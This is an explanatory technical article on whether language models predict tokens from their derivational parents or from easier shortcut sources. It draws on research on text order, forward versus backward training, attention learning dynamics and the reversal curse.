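# Do language models treat later text as derived from earlier text, or use the easiest predictive source?

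## Text order, derivation order and next-token prediction

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and gives the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. Developers train such models mainly by having them predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus, and the models generate new text by repeating the same prediction. In much of the corpus, readers take later lines to follow from earlier ones, as when a proof runs from premises to a theorem or a worked answer runs from given numbers to a result. A model doesn't have to treat the lines this way, because training rewards it for predicting the right next word, and it may be able to do that using parts of the text other than the line from which the writer derived the word.

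Text order is the order in which statements appear on the page. Derivation order is the order in which someone worked them out, each from the ones it depends on. The two often differ because people who write or reason typically know their goal before they have the exact argument or phrasing, as Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Looking beyond the next token*. For example, an abstract gives a paper's finding before the paper describes the work that led to it.

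### How a model predicts the next token

The units of prediction are tokens: words, parts of words, digits, punctuation marks. For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the chain rule of probability gives

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

or, more briefly, the product over i of p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), where the bar means "given". This is an identity. It holds for any distribution over texts, whatever process wrote them, so a sufficiently powerful next-token predictor could in principle match even texts that people planned from the end backwards. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call this the most tempting defence of the method. They add that it concerns only what a model could represent, and leaves open what training will find.

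The identity also holds in every other order, such as predicting the last token first and working leftwards. Each way of splitting the probability of a whole text into one prediction per token is called a factorization, and the left-to-right one is a convention. Thankaraj and colleagues altered the left-to-right factorization without modifying the network. They copied a passage from later in a training text to an earlier point, between two marker tokens, so that the model had to predict part of the outcome before the steps that lead to it.

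Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the sum of −log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) over the corpus. At each position the model receives the correct earlier tokens, even where its own guesses would have been wrong. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) calls this teacher forcing. When a model learns to predict the last line of a worked calculation, its input therefore includes the correct second-to-last line, whether or not it could have produced that line. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the revealed part of an answer can let a model fit the remaining tokens by a trivial rule.

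Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer moves information between tokens by attention. In the same textbook's chapter on the architecture, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) reduce attention to a weighted sum. Each position i holds a vector, and an attention head (one of many small units working in parallel) computes

headᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, summed over positions j ≤ i,

where vⱼ carries information from position j and the weight αᵢⱼ grows with the match between a "query" computed at i and a "key" computed at j. The restriction j ≤ i is the causal mask. It sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which turns their weights into zero, so a prediction can draw only on the tokens to its left. Layers of this kind stack up, from a dozen to a hundred or so, and a value can therefore travel through several positions in the course of a single prediction.

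The causal mask enforces only text order. It does not mark which earlier tokens the next token is derived from. Training sets the queries and keys, so an attention head can learn to retrieve "the value of the variable named on this line" or "the number after the last equals sign", depending on which lowers the loss.

### One calculation, written three ways

Take a short calculation in derivation order:

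`a = 3; b = a + 4 = 7; c = 2b = 14`

A statement or token is a parent of another if the second came directly from it. The parents of the 14 are the 7 and the instruction 2b. The 3 is a parent of the 7 and affects the 14 only through the 7. A predictive source is any earlier token, or any fact stored in the weights, that a model uses to predict the next token. Here the parents and the predictive sources are roughly the same, because the easiest way to get 14 from the text is to double the 7, which is also how the writer got it.

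Now put the conclusion first:

`c = 14; c = 2b; b = a + 4 = 7; a = 3`

The writer still obtained 14 by doubling 7, but both of 14's parents now appear to its right, where the mask hides them. With no earlier text to use, the model can predict 14 only from general frequencies. Later in the line, the model can predict 7 from 14, the reverse of the writer's derivation. The writer got 7 by adding 4 to 3. The model has not yet seen 3, but it has seen 14 and 2b, and halving 14 gives 7. The writer chose 3 freely, but it is now the most predictable number on the line because it must equal 7 − 4.

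Suppose the writer picks a uniformly from the integers 1 to 9 and always applies the same two rules. In derivation order, the three values have probabilities 1/9, 1 and 1. With the conclusion first, c is one of the nine even numbers from 10 to 26, so the probabilities are again 1/9, 1 and 1. All of the uncertainty is in whichever value comes first. By the chain rule, the probability of the whole text is the product of the three, which is 1/9 in either order, so a perfect predictor has the same total loss on both texts. The order does change the computation needed to predict each token.

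In a third version the writer, having finished, goes back and inserts the result above the last line:

`a = 3; b = a + 4 = 7; answer: 14; c = 2b = 14`

The final 14 still has 7 and 2b as its parents, but a copy of it now appears a few tokens earlier, and copying takes no arithmetic. The copy is therefore a shortcut, meaning a predictive source that gives the right token on the training data and is easier to use than the derivation. "Easier" here means easier for training to find, which depends on the network and the data as well as on the sum.

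Small transformers can learn to copy from earlier text. The standard example is induction, which means predicting "B" after "A" if "AB" appeared earlier. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi et al., 2024) tested this by giving the characters in 100 children's stories random two-token names and checking whether models could predict the second token of a name that had already appeared. Models with 30 million parameters or fewer, trained only on next-token prediction, did this badly or hardly at all. At 100 million parameters, which is very small by present standards, they had caught up with models trained to predict two tokens at once.

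### Two hypotheses and how to tell them apart

The derivation hypothesis is that a model computes a token from its parents. If so, changing a parent changes the prediction as the derivation requires, and changing other text while keeping the parents fixed has no effect. The easiest-source hypothesis is that a model computes a token from whichever source predicts it well and is easiest to use, and uses the parents only when they are that source.

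The two hypotheses predict the same output on ordinary text. In the third version above, a model that doubles 7 and a model that copies 14 both write 14, with equal confidence and equal loss. A high score on any number of such texts therefore doesn't favor either hypothesis. To tell them apart, a test has to separate the sources, which it can do in three ways.

The first test puts the two sources in conflict. If an experimenter changes the inserted line to "answer: 18" and leaves the rest alone, doubling b still gives 14, but copying the line gives 18. The second test reorders the lines. A model that has learned to double the last number it received will be right when the lines are in derivation order, but if "b = 7" comes before "a = 3", it will answer 6. The third test is intervention, which means changing one part of the text, or of the model's internal activations, to see what changes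 later. If the experimenter changes the text to "b = a + 4 = 9", a model that uses the written value of b will continue with 18, while one that recomputes b from a will continue with 14. Both models do arithmetic, but only the answer 18 depends on the written value of b, which a reader would point to as the source.

A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations, is a weaker tool. If a probe can recover the value 7, that establishes that the information is somewhere in the network, but testing whether the 14 depends on it requires an intervention.

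In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) report the experiment closest to the a, b, c example. They trained a 37.8-million-parameter transformer on 17-line programs. Each of the first 16 lines sets a variable equal to a digit or to another variable, and the last line names a variable whose value the model must give. Finding that value takes up to four steps, and other chains in the program serve as distractors. Accuracy was near 12% at first, then jumped to 56%. At that stage the model mostly gave the number on the first or second line. This worked fairly well because the program generator tended to put the starting values of long chains near the top. Much later in training, accuracy rose above 99.9%.

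The model still used its shortcut on some programs, although one would conclude from its score alone that it had learned to follow chains instead. Wu and colleagues found this by intervening on the model. They ran it on a copy of each program with a different starting digit, transplanted activations from that run into the original one, and noted where the transplant changed the answer. For most programs, the digit moved along the chain, assignment by assignment, through the middle layers. But when the answer was on line 1 and the chain had two or more steps, the digit went straight to the final position in the earliest layers, bypassing the chain. That route stayed active throughout training. The finished model therefore got nearly every answer right by two methods, using the shortcut where it was good enough and following the chain elsewhere.

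In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer network of the GPT-2 type (an early OpenAI design) on chains such as "a=6+2, b=a-3, c=4+b", asking for the final value without intermediate steps. Combining the numbers in the order they appear, 6+2−3+4, gives 9, and so does calculating a, then b, then c. The two methods can give different answers when a line subtracts a variable, as in b = 3 − a, because the numbers that make up a then need their signs reversed.

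The order of lines in the training problems determined which method the network learned. When every problem was in derivation order, it scored 100% on chains of up to five steps and nearly 90% on chains of seven, longer than any it had trained on, and subtracted variables reduced its accuracy only a little. When the lines were shuffled in training, its accuracy on five-step problems, even ones presented in derivation order, fell from 92% with no subtracted variable to 20% with one and 4% with two. The network trained in derivation order computed each value from its parent variable, but it found the parent by position. In its training problems, the variable on each line always came from the line before, so, as Lin and colleagues observe, the network never had to keep track of which variable was which.

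Both experiments used small networks and artificial text. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) offers suggestive evidence from a model trained on ordinary text. It examines attention in Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, at three points in its training. On chains of identities in English ("The Alpha is the Bravo", and so on), attention heads point from each item to the one before it. On chains of assignments in code, the pattern forms later and stays shallower. We would expect this pattern if the model were following a derivation, but attention weights only show where a head draws information from, and the model's answer may not depend on that information.

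### Three places where the question arises

A model can base its predictions on information in its weights, in the prompt, or in text it has just written, and evidence about one of these sources does not necessarily apply to the others.

The first predictive source is facts stored in the weights. A model trained many times on the a, b, c exercise may complete "c =" with 14 even when the lines for a and b are missing. It can no longer access the training text that contained the derivation, only whatever association its weights retained. That association can depend on the order of the training text. A model trained on "A is B" may fail to recall A when asked about B, which is called the reversal curse. Experiments on calculation therefore have to rule out recall from the weights. Lin and colleagues removed from their test set any problem whose opening steps, beyond the first, matched a training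 problem, in case the network remembered an intermediate result instead of calculating it.

Statements in a prompt are easier to study. As Jurafsky and Martin stress, prompting changes the context and the activations but not the weights, so anyone can edit a line, move it or contradict it and compare the answers. Order still matters, because the mask also applies within the prompt. If "c = 2b" comes before "b = 7", the vectors at "c = 2b" cannot contain the 7, and the model has to combine the two statements at a later position. If it must also answer immediately, all of that work has to fit into the layers before the first token of the answer. An extreme case is the satisfiability puzzles that *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) uses as a test, where the model must make each variable true or false so that a whole logical formula is true, and the first value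 it writes must already belong to a complete solution. Large models can use shortcuts here too. When Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answer three-step arithmetic chains without writing out intermediate steps, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% once two of the lines subtracted a variable.

The third place is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a model writes before its final answer. Here the model is not given the correct earlier tokens. Each token it generates joins the context for the next, so a mistaken 7 becomes part of the evidence for c. Bachmann and Nagarajan work through the familiar worry that an error becomes likely over many tokens. With an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of at least one error within 200 tokens is above 86%.

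We can ask whether the model computed each step of a trace from the earlier steps it appears to rest on. We can also ask this about the answer readout, the step in which the model produces its final answer from the question and the finished trace. The model may get that answer from the trace, from the question alone, or from a fact in its weights. In the last two cases, the written steps may be post-hoc rationalization, text that justifies an answer already settled. Traces also tend to state a result and then repeat it, which recreates the third version of the example, with several copies of the 14 to choose from. An experimenter can change the 7 in a trace and let the model carry on, much as with a prompt. But the model then continues from a line it did not write and perhaps never would have, so its response to the altered text may differ from what it does with its own.

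## What the training objective and gradient descent favour, in theory

The training objective and gradient descent could each push a language model towards or away from deriving later text from earlier text. The objective is the loss from the previous section, the sum of −log p over the corpus. Gradient descent reduces this loss in small steps. At each step, it computes how the loss would change with each weight, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The objective determines which predictions are good. If a network could make the same good prediction in several ways, which way it learns depends on gradient descent, the architecture and the text.

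### Is next-token prediction blind to direction?

Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, argues that the training objective favours neither forward nor reversed text. The central theorem is that for any setting of a network's weights, a corresponding setting has exactly the same loss on a copy of the corpus in which every text is reversed character by character. This requires a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) that cuts the reversed text at the same places, and a way of encoding positions that can be flipped. Sahasrabudhe infers, without running experiments, that matched training runs on the two corpora should have indistinguishable learning curves, and that any left-to-right direction in a chain of thought must come from the data or from an additional, asymmetric training signal.

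The proof leaves out the case that matters most here, because it reverses the causal mask along with the text. With the usual mask, a model trained on the three-token text A B C predicts B from A, and C from A and B. If the text is written as C B A and the mask is reversed too, each position can draw only on tokens to its right. The model still predicts B from A, and C from A and B, so the loss is the same. But a developer who trains a model on reversed text keeps the usual mask, so that model has to predict B from C, and A from C and B. The theorem doesn't show that a network learns this problem as well as the original one.

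Sahasrabudhe's second argument is sound, but it applies only to a perfect predictor. By the chain rule, such a predictor has the same total loss in either direction, as in the a, b, c calculation. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, prove this for any token order, in terms of perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token.

This holds for a true distribution, which a trained network only approximates. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, split a model's expected loss into two terms:

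expected loss = H(P) + D(P ‖ model).

H(P), the entropy of the text, is the loss of a perfect predictor. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. By the chain rule, H(P) is the same whether the text is predicted forward or backward, but D can differ. So any difference in loss between a forward and a backward model comes from how well each has learned the same distribution.

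### Forward and backward models compared

Papadopoulos and colleagues measured that difference. They trained pairs of transformers on web text, identical except that one predicted the next token and the other the previous one. With 405 million parameters, a context of 256 tokens and about 27 billion tokens of training, the English forward model reached a loss of 2.880 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and the backward model 2.902. In French the figures were 2.788 and 2.862. The gap tends to grow with the size of the network:

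| Parameters | Backward loss relative to forward, English | Backward loss relative to forward, French |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 million | −0.33% | +0.15% |
| 13.7 million | +0.10% | +0.63% |
| 22.0 million | +0.11% | +1.49% |
| 55.6 million | +0.26% | +1.64% |
| 162 million | +0.49% | +2.07% |
| 405 million | +0.76% | +2.65% |

The gap also grows as the context lengthens from 16 tokens to 512, which suggests that long-range connections in the text cause it. Six more languages, including Turkish, Finnish and Vietnamese, had a gap in the same direction. Most of the recurrent networks, an older type of model without attention, did too. The question goes back to Claude Shannon, who in 1951 had people guess the next or the previous letter of a text. Guessing backwards felt much harder to them, but their scores were only slightly worse.

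Luo and colleagues criticise earlier comparisons of this kind, including the one by Papadopoulos and colleagues, for details that make the forward and backward models score slightly different sequences. One complaint is that Papadopoulos and colleagues retrained the tokenizer on reversed text, but they did this only in a side check. Their main comparison used one tokenizer for both directions. Luo and colleagues trained 27 models of 124 to 774 million parameters on neuroscience papers, under a protocol that follows their proof exactly. As in Papadopoulos and colleagues' comparison, the forward models had lower perplexity than the backward ones, and the gap widened with model size. Models trained on one fixed, scrambled order of tokens did far worse than either.

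The learning curves differ slightly, contrary to Sahasrabudhe's prediction, but a larger backward model usually outperforms a smaller forward one. The gap is also an average over all tokens, and most tokens in web text depend more on grammar and phrasing than on any argument. A forward advantage in English is therefore weak evidence that models follow derivations.

*Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring the order of reasoning. It used GPT-2, a forward model, to score short passages with their sentences in the original order and in reverse. Half of the passages described causes followed by effects, and in the other half the order of the sentences hardly mattered. Reversing the sentences lowered the probability of the causal passages more than that of the others.

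Taguchi (2026) points out in *Reversing the text is not reversing the path* that this compares two different texts under one model. The chain rule's equality doesn't apply here, because it concerns one text that a model predicts in two orders. Taguchi scored all 24 orderings of each four-sentence passage, using five models of 124 million to 4 billion parameters. The original order ranked high for both causal and non-causal passages. Causal order accounted for only 8% to 15% of the original order's typical distance from the middle of the ranking, and the rest came from its being the order in which the passage was written. Even the non-causal passages had pronouns that referred back and connectives in their proper places. A model can therefore strongly prefer the original order mostly for reasons unrelated to whether one sentence follows from another.

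### Why one direction can be harder to learn

Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of the computations involved. Their clearest example is multiplication. They generated 100 million lines, each with two primes below 100,000, the smaller first, followed by their product. The choice of primes carries 17.64 nats of uncertainty and determines everything else on the line, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of 17.64 nats per line whether it read the line forwards or backwards.

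The forward model's loss was 22.2 nats. It did as well as possible on the primes but lost another 4.55 nats on the product because it had learned multiplication imperfectly. The backward model, which predicted the product first, had a loss of about 30 nats. The product determines both primes, but the model got less than one bit of information from it about the larger one. Given the larger prime, it could find the smaller one by division almost perfectly.

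In the conclusion-first version of the a, b, c calculation, order mattered little because a model could halve 14 about as easily as it could double 7. Factoring is much harder than multiplying, so order makes a large difference when a text contains a product and its factors. *What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) reports similar evidence from a controlled simulation, in which left-to-right models were more accurate than right-to-left ones even where an ideal model would have had no uncertainty.

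A random walk gives an example without hard arithmetic. Pannatier, Courdier and Fleuret (2024), in *σ-GPTs*, consider a number that starts at 100, 120, 130 or 140 with equal probability. At each step it goes up or down by one, with probability 2/5 each, or stays the same with probability 1/5. A model can predict the next value from only the current value and these fixed probabilities, but to predict the previous value it has to work out where the walk could have started and how many paths lead from there.

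Suppose the value after two steps is 101. The walk began at 100, so after one step it was at 100 or 101. The first route has probability 1/5 × 2/5 and the second 2/5 × 1/5, so the two are equally likely. If the value after two steps is 102, the previous value was certainly 101. The forward rule is always the same, but the backward rule depends on the value and the number of steps taken, and a model trained only from left to right never has to learn it.

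Under the chain rule, a text's probability is the same whatever order its tokens are predicted in, but a trained network can depart far from this. Pannatier and colleagues built a network to predict tokens in any order. After training on random orders of web text, a version with 345 million parameters had a left-to-right perplexity of 30.43, against 18.14 for an ordinary model. Longer training and larger networks did not close the gap. Perplexity fell to 18.64 when training started with half of the texts in left-to-right order and gradually phased that order out. The architecture could therefore represent the distribution nearly as well as the ordinary model, but training on random orders alone didn't find weights that did so.

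For natural language, the explanation is more speculative. Papadopoulos and colleagues model a text as two strings of bits, where each bit of the second string depends on some bits of the first. The rule is sparse if each bit depends on only a few. The inverse of a sparse rule is usually less sparse, and their transformers learned sparser rules more easily. They suggest that languages evolved to be sparse in the forward direction because people can teach each other such languages more easily. They did not test this on real languages.

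In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained matched forward and backward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on 435 billion tokens. The backward models learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss. Their simpler explanation, that the text to the left of a token is on average more informative about it than the text to the right, cannot be right as they state it, because by the chain rule the two averages are equal over a whole text. However, the amount of this information that a network of limited size extracts can differ between the two directions.

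*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) turns that last idea into a formal measure called epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data and store in its weights. The area between the training loss curve and its final level gives a rough estimate of it. Shannon information is the same in every order because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, but epiplexity depends on the order. Finzi and colleagues report that networks learn more structure from some factorizations, and perform better on unfamiliar tasks, even though their training loss stays higher. A network may learn more from an order that requires it to work out something difficult than from one in which every step is easy.

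### Causal and anticausal prediction

A model predicts each result from what produced it when a text follows derivation order, and has to predict in the reverse direction when the conclusion comes first. In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) apply existing terms to this difference: causal learning means predicting an effect from its cause, and anticausal learning means predicting a cause from its effect. Summarization is causal, because someone wrote the summary from the article. Inferring a reviewer's opinion from the review is anticausal, because the opinion led to the text. Question answering can be either, depending on whether the question or the answer came first. In one well-known dataset, annotators wrote questions to fit passages already chosen as answers, while in another, people answered questions taken from real searches.

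The distinction rests on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that the process that generates a cause and the process that turns it into an effect contain no information about each other. In the calculation, for example, the rule "double b" is the same however b got its value. The shortest description of cause and effect together should then give the cause first, followed by the effect given the cause. The opposite order tends to make the description longer, because the distribution of effects and the rule for inferring causes from them share information.

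Jin and colleagues tested this on six sets of translations for which they knew the original language. They measured how many bits a model needed to encode each set as it learned, once with the original first and once with the translation first. Encoding the original first took fewer bits in five of the six sets. For English texts translated into Spanish, it took 2,080 kilobits, compared with 2,427 for the translation first. The exception was French translated into English, which took 759 kilobits with the original first and 703 with the translation first. They suggest that the small size of that dataset may explain this, and they had no reliable test of statistical significance for any of the six.

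They also ran an experiment with a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. This cipher is its own inverse, so without noise the two directions are equally hard. They then added noise to the text that served as the effect. With English as the cause, predicting the corrupted cipher text from clean English scored 19.2 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference text. Recovering the English from the corrupted cipher text scored 7.8.

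The attention mask and the order of the text determine what a language model must predict from what, so it cannot choose the direction with the shorter description. It predicts in the causal direction when a worked solution is written in derivation order, and in the anticausal direction when an abstract opens with the finding. Jin and colleagues studied pairs of texts, not tokens within a text, so applying their results to next-token prediction is an extrapolation. If it holds, a model should learn the derivation more easily from text written in derivation order.

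### How attention settles on the parent

In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) prove a result about how gradient descent trains a small transformer to draw on one earlier token and ignore the others.

In the task, a hidden graph gives each position in a sequence at most one parent, always an earlier position. The graph is the same for every sequence, but the experimenter draws a new random rule π for each one, where π(s′|s) is the probability that a parent with value s has a child with value s′. The tokens are then generated in order, using π and the value of each token's parent. Tokens without a parent are drawn from μ, the long-run frequencies of values under π. The last token is random, and the network has to predict what its child would be. Since the rule is new each time, the network can learn it only by counting parent–child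 pairs in the sequence, which requires knowing which token is the parent of which.

A transformer with two attention layers can do this. In the first layer, every position copies the value of its parent. In the second, the last position attends to all tokens whose parent has the same value as the last token, and averages them. If the parent is always the immediately preceding token, this is the induction mechanism from the previous section.

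At the start of training, each position attends equally to all earlier ones. Let Aᵢⱼ be the score that position i gives to position j. Nichani and colleagues calculate that, up to a small error, the push that gradient descent gives to Aᵢⱼ depends on

gᵢⱼ = E[ Σ P(sⱼ = s, sᵢ = s′) · π(s′|s) / μ(s′) ] − 1,

where the sum runs over all values s and s′, and E averages over the random rules. The ratio π(s′|s)/μ(s′) is how much more likely s′ becomes once we know that its parent is s. The quantity gᵢⱼ is therefore large when the tokens at j and i go together as a parent and child would, and zero when they are unrelated. Attention weights have to sum to one, so the position with the largest g gains attention at the expense of the rest.

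When j is the parent of i, gᵢⱼ equals the chi-squared mutual information between the two tokens,

Σ P(s, s′)² / (P(s) P(s′)) − 1,

averaged over the rules. Like Shannon's mutual information, which counts in bits how much one variable reveals about another, it is zero for independent variables and increases as they become more closely related.

By the data processing inequality, if W affects Z only through Y, then W cannot carry more information about Z than Y does. Every edge in the graph runs forward and each token has one parent, so any other earlier token is connected to token i only through i's parent and carries less information about token i than the parent does. For such a token j, gᵢⱼ is at most the average of the information that the parent carries about token i and the smaller amount that token j carries, so the parent has the largest g.

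The first update raises the parent's score the most, which gives the parent a larger share of the attention. Each further update adds to its lead until nearly all of the attention is on the parent. A position with no parent has g = 0 everywhere and continues to attend evenly. A second stage of training then fits the second layer and brings the loss close to its minimum. The trained network also works on rules unlike the ones it saw in training.

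The proof covers a simplified attention-only network, trained one layer at a time, with most of its weights fixed at zero or other set values. Nichani and colleagues chose those values after seeing less restricted two-layer networks learn the same pattern on several graphs.

A small example illustrates the inequality. Let A be a random bit. B is a copy of A that has a 10% chance of being flipped, and C is a copy of B with the same chance. B agrees with C 90% of the time and carries 0.531 bits of information about it. A agrees with C when neither copy was flipped or both were, which happens 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of the time, and it carries 0.320 bits. If we put the same 10% flip chance into the formula for g, the parent B scores 0.64 and the grandparent A scores 0.512, so attention at C moves towards B, the bit it was copied from.

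### Several parents

Most steps in a real derivation depend on more than one earlier item, or parent, as the 14 did in the a, b, c calculation. Nichani and colleagues show that a transformer can handle several parents by giving each one its own attention head. Training found this arrangement in their experiments with two or three parents, but they did not prove that it always will. It could fail through head collapse, in which several heads attend to the same parent and leave others out.

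Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information*, prove a result for several parents, but they change the training objective to do so. They give each attention head its own target relation, such as the probability of a child given its first parent alone, or given its second parent alone. Training then maximises a measure of information built around these relations. They prove that one version of this measure makes the attention pattern match the hidden graph. Their proof does not show that ordinary next-token training, which has no such targets, would find all of the parents.

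The proof also requires each parent, taken alone, to have a different relation to the child. This excludes some derivations that a person would find trivial. Suppose C is 1 when exactly one of two random bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. The two bits together determine C, but neither alone carries any information about it, so a method that looks for informative tokens one at a time would miss both.

### When a restatement comes first

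In Nichani and colleagues' proof, attention goes to the parent because the parent is the most informative of the earlier tokens. The gradient does not depend on how a token was derived. Suppose that, in the chain of bits, the writer works out C and then inserts a copy of it earlier on the page, between B and C, and that the copy is wrong 1% of the time. The copy plays the same role as the line "answer: 14". It carries 0.919 bits of information about C, while B carries 0.531, so it is the best single source for predicting C even though it was derived from C.

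This case is an illustration outside the theorem, which assumes that every edge runs forward in the text. Here the edge from C to its copy runs backward. Applying the formula for g anyway gives a result that depends on the rule:

| Earlier token | Information about C | g if every text has 10% flips | g if half the texts have 10% flips and half have 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the grandparent | 0.320 bits | 0.512 | 0 |
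| B, the parent | 0.531 bits | 0.640 | 0.640 |
| Copy of C | 0.919 bits | 0.784 | 0 |

The copy scores highest if the rule never changes, but if the rule varies from text to text, as it does in Nichani and colleagues' task, the parent scores highest and the copy scores zero. This is because their network receives a loss only on the token after the end of the sequence, and it uses the earlier tokens to infer the rule. Pairing C with a copy of itself gives no information about the rule that produced C. A task that requires a network to infer the rule from the text can therefore favour the derivation even when a copy is available.

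Ordinary language-model training has a loss on every token, including C, and the copy predicts C better than B does. The best possible loss on C is 1 bit with neither source, 0.469 bits with B alone, 0.081 with the copy alone, and 0.056 with both. A network that has not yet learned to use the copy can therefore reduce its loss by 0.531 bits by learning to use B. Once it uses the copy, learning to use B reduces the loss by only another 0.025 bits, about a twentieth as much. The shortcut thus removes most of the benefit of learning the derivation.

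Some of the incentive to use B returns if the copy of C is sometimes missing. If one text in ten lacks the copy, the average gain from learning to use B triples, to about 0.076 bits. This may be why Wu and colleagues' network, whose shortcut failed on many of the programs, eventually learned to follow chains of assignments. In the path-star task, a graph puzzle that Bachmann and Nagarajan designed, the part of the answer already shown during training can have the same effect as the copy of C.

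## Experiments on facts learned in one direction

A model that has learned a fact from one sentence can't always use it to answer every question the fact answers, as it could if the sentence were in its prompt. In the reversal curse, for example, a model trained on "A is B" fails to give A when asked about B.

### The original experiments

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, used invented people, so that no model could have read about them before. For 30 people they put the name before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30 they put the description first. They described 30 more in both orders, in separate documents, so that a model could learn that such statements are reversible. They then fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on 30 paraphrases of each statement (fine-tuning is further training on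 a small, specialised set of texts). The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave these results:

| Order in training | Accuracy when the question keeps the order | Accuracy when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is partly due to the scoring, which required an exact match, and descriptions are harder to match exactly than names. The zeros reflect more than weak recall, because the model, given a description, assigned the right name no more probability than a random name from the training set. Smaller versions of GPT-3 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model failed in the same way, and so did the smallest GPT-3 when Berglund and colleagues enlarged the training set to 40,000 documents.

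Berglund and colleagues also tested facts about real people. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named 79% of them, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it each of those parents and asked for a child, it succeeded for only 33% of the pairs, even though one right answer in ten tries counted as a success. For example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. They call this evidence tentative because they did not know what was in GPT-4's training data, and its developers may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals. However, Llama models without such training had the same gap, probably because few texts mention a celebrity's parent first.

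The failure disappears when the fact is in the prompt. After three worked examples, Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 an invented statement in one order and asked for it in the other. All four model sizes answered 97% to 100% of the questions correctly. Because the whole statement comes before the answer, attention can find B and retrieve the A beside it.

### Why the update goes one way

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, explain the failure by looking at what a single training step changes. In their simplest model, a table of weights Θ holds a score for every pair of tokens, and the probability that y follows x is

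p(y | x) = exp Θ(x, y) / Σ exp Θ(x, v), summed over all tokens v.

In this case, each token has its own separate coordinate, while the general version uses vectors. When the model trains on "A, B", the loss is −log p(B | A). Its gradient with respect to the score Θ(A, B) is p(B | A) − 1. For any other score in row A, the gradient is the current probability of the token that score belongs to. The loss does not depend on row B, so the gradient for that row is zero.

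Suppose there are four tokens and every score starts at zero, so every probability is 25%. One gradient step of size 1 adds 0.75 to the score of B after A and subtracts 0.25 from the other three scores in that row. The probability of B given A rises to 48%. The probability of A given B stays at 25% because it depends only on row B, which the step did not change.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues study whether a model can learn reversal as a general rule from other examples. Their training data includes both directions of every pair except one, which appears in only one direction. They prove that the training loss can become arbitrarily small while the loss on the missing direction stays high. The proof assumes that the tokens' vectors are fixed, random and nearly perpendicular to each other, so training on one pair barely affects the model's predictions for another. They find the same asymmetry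 in a one-layer transformer, again under simplifying assumptions.

Even if Sahasrabudhe is right that the training objective favors neither a corpus nor the same corpus reversed, an update on a single sentence favors one direction of that sentence over the other.

### The factorization curse

*The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) treats the same failure as a case of a more general problem. In a true distribution, the chain rule requires p(A) · p(B | A) to equal p(B) · p(A | B), but nothing in left-to-right training makes a network's values for these two products agree. Kitouni and colleagues call this kind of mismatch between orders the factorization curse.

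This account implies that reversing the training text token by token will not help, because names usually take several tokens. "Daphne Barrington" becomes "Barrington Daphne", and a model that learns to predict this still hasn't learned to produce the name in its usual order. Kitouni and colleagues tested the idea on invented pairs of two-token keys and two-token values. Left-to-right training gave 100% accuracy from key to value and 0% from value to key, and adding token-reversed copies changed neither figure. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, by Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), instead keeps names and other chosen phrases whole while reversing the text around them. Models trained this way did far better on reversed questions than standard models trained with the same compute.

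Reversing whole phrases also solved the key-value task, but it can make a model confuse a relation with its reverse. Kitouni and colleagues extended the task to chains in which A points to B and B points to C. A network trained on phrase-reversed text without markers made the wrong inference 44% of the time. The errors stopped when they put markers around the reversed text.

Their own remedy changes the training objective. They hide a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, and train the network to fill them in from the visible tokens on either side. This gave 100% accuracy in both directions on the key-value task, while always hiding the same share gave only about 20%.

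They then built WikiReversal, a more realistic test based on Wikipedia passages with labelled entities and relations. For "Paris is the capital of France", a forward question asks for the later entity, France, and a backward question asks for the earlier one, Paris. The models had to answer without seeing the passage.

| Model and training | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned left to right | 21% | 5.2% |
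| 100 million parameters, left to right | 14% | 4.3% |
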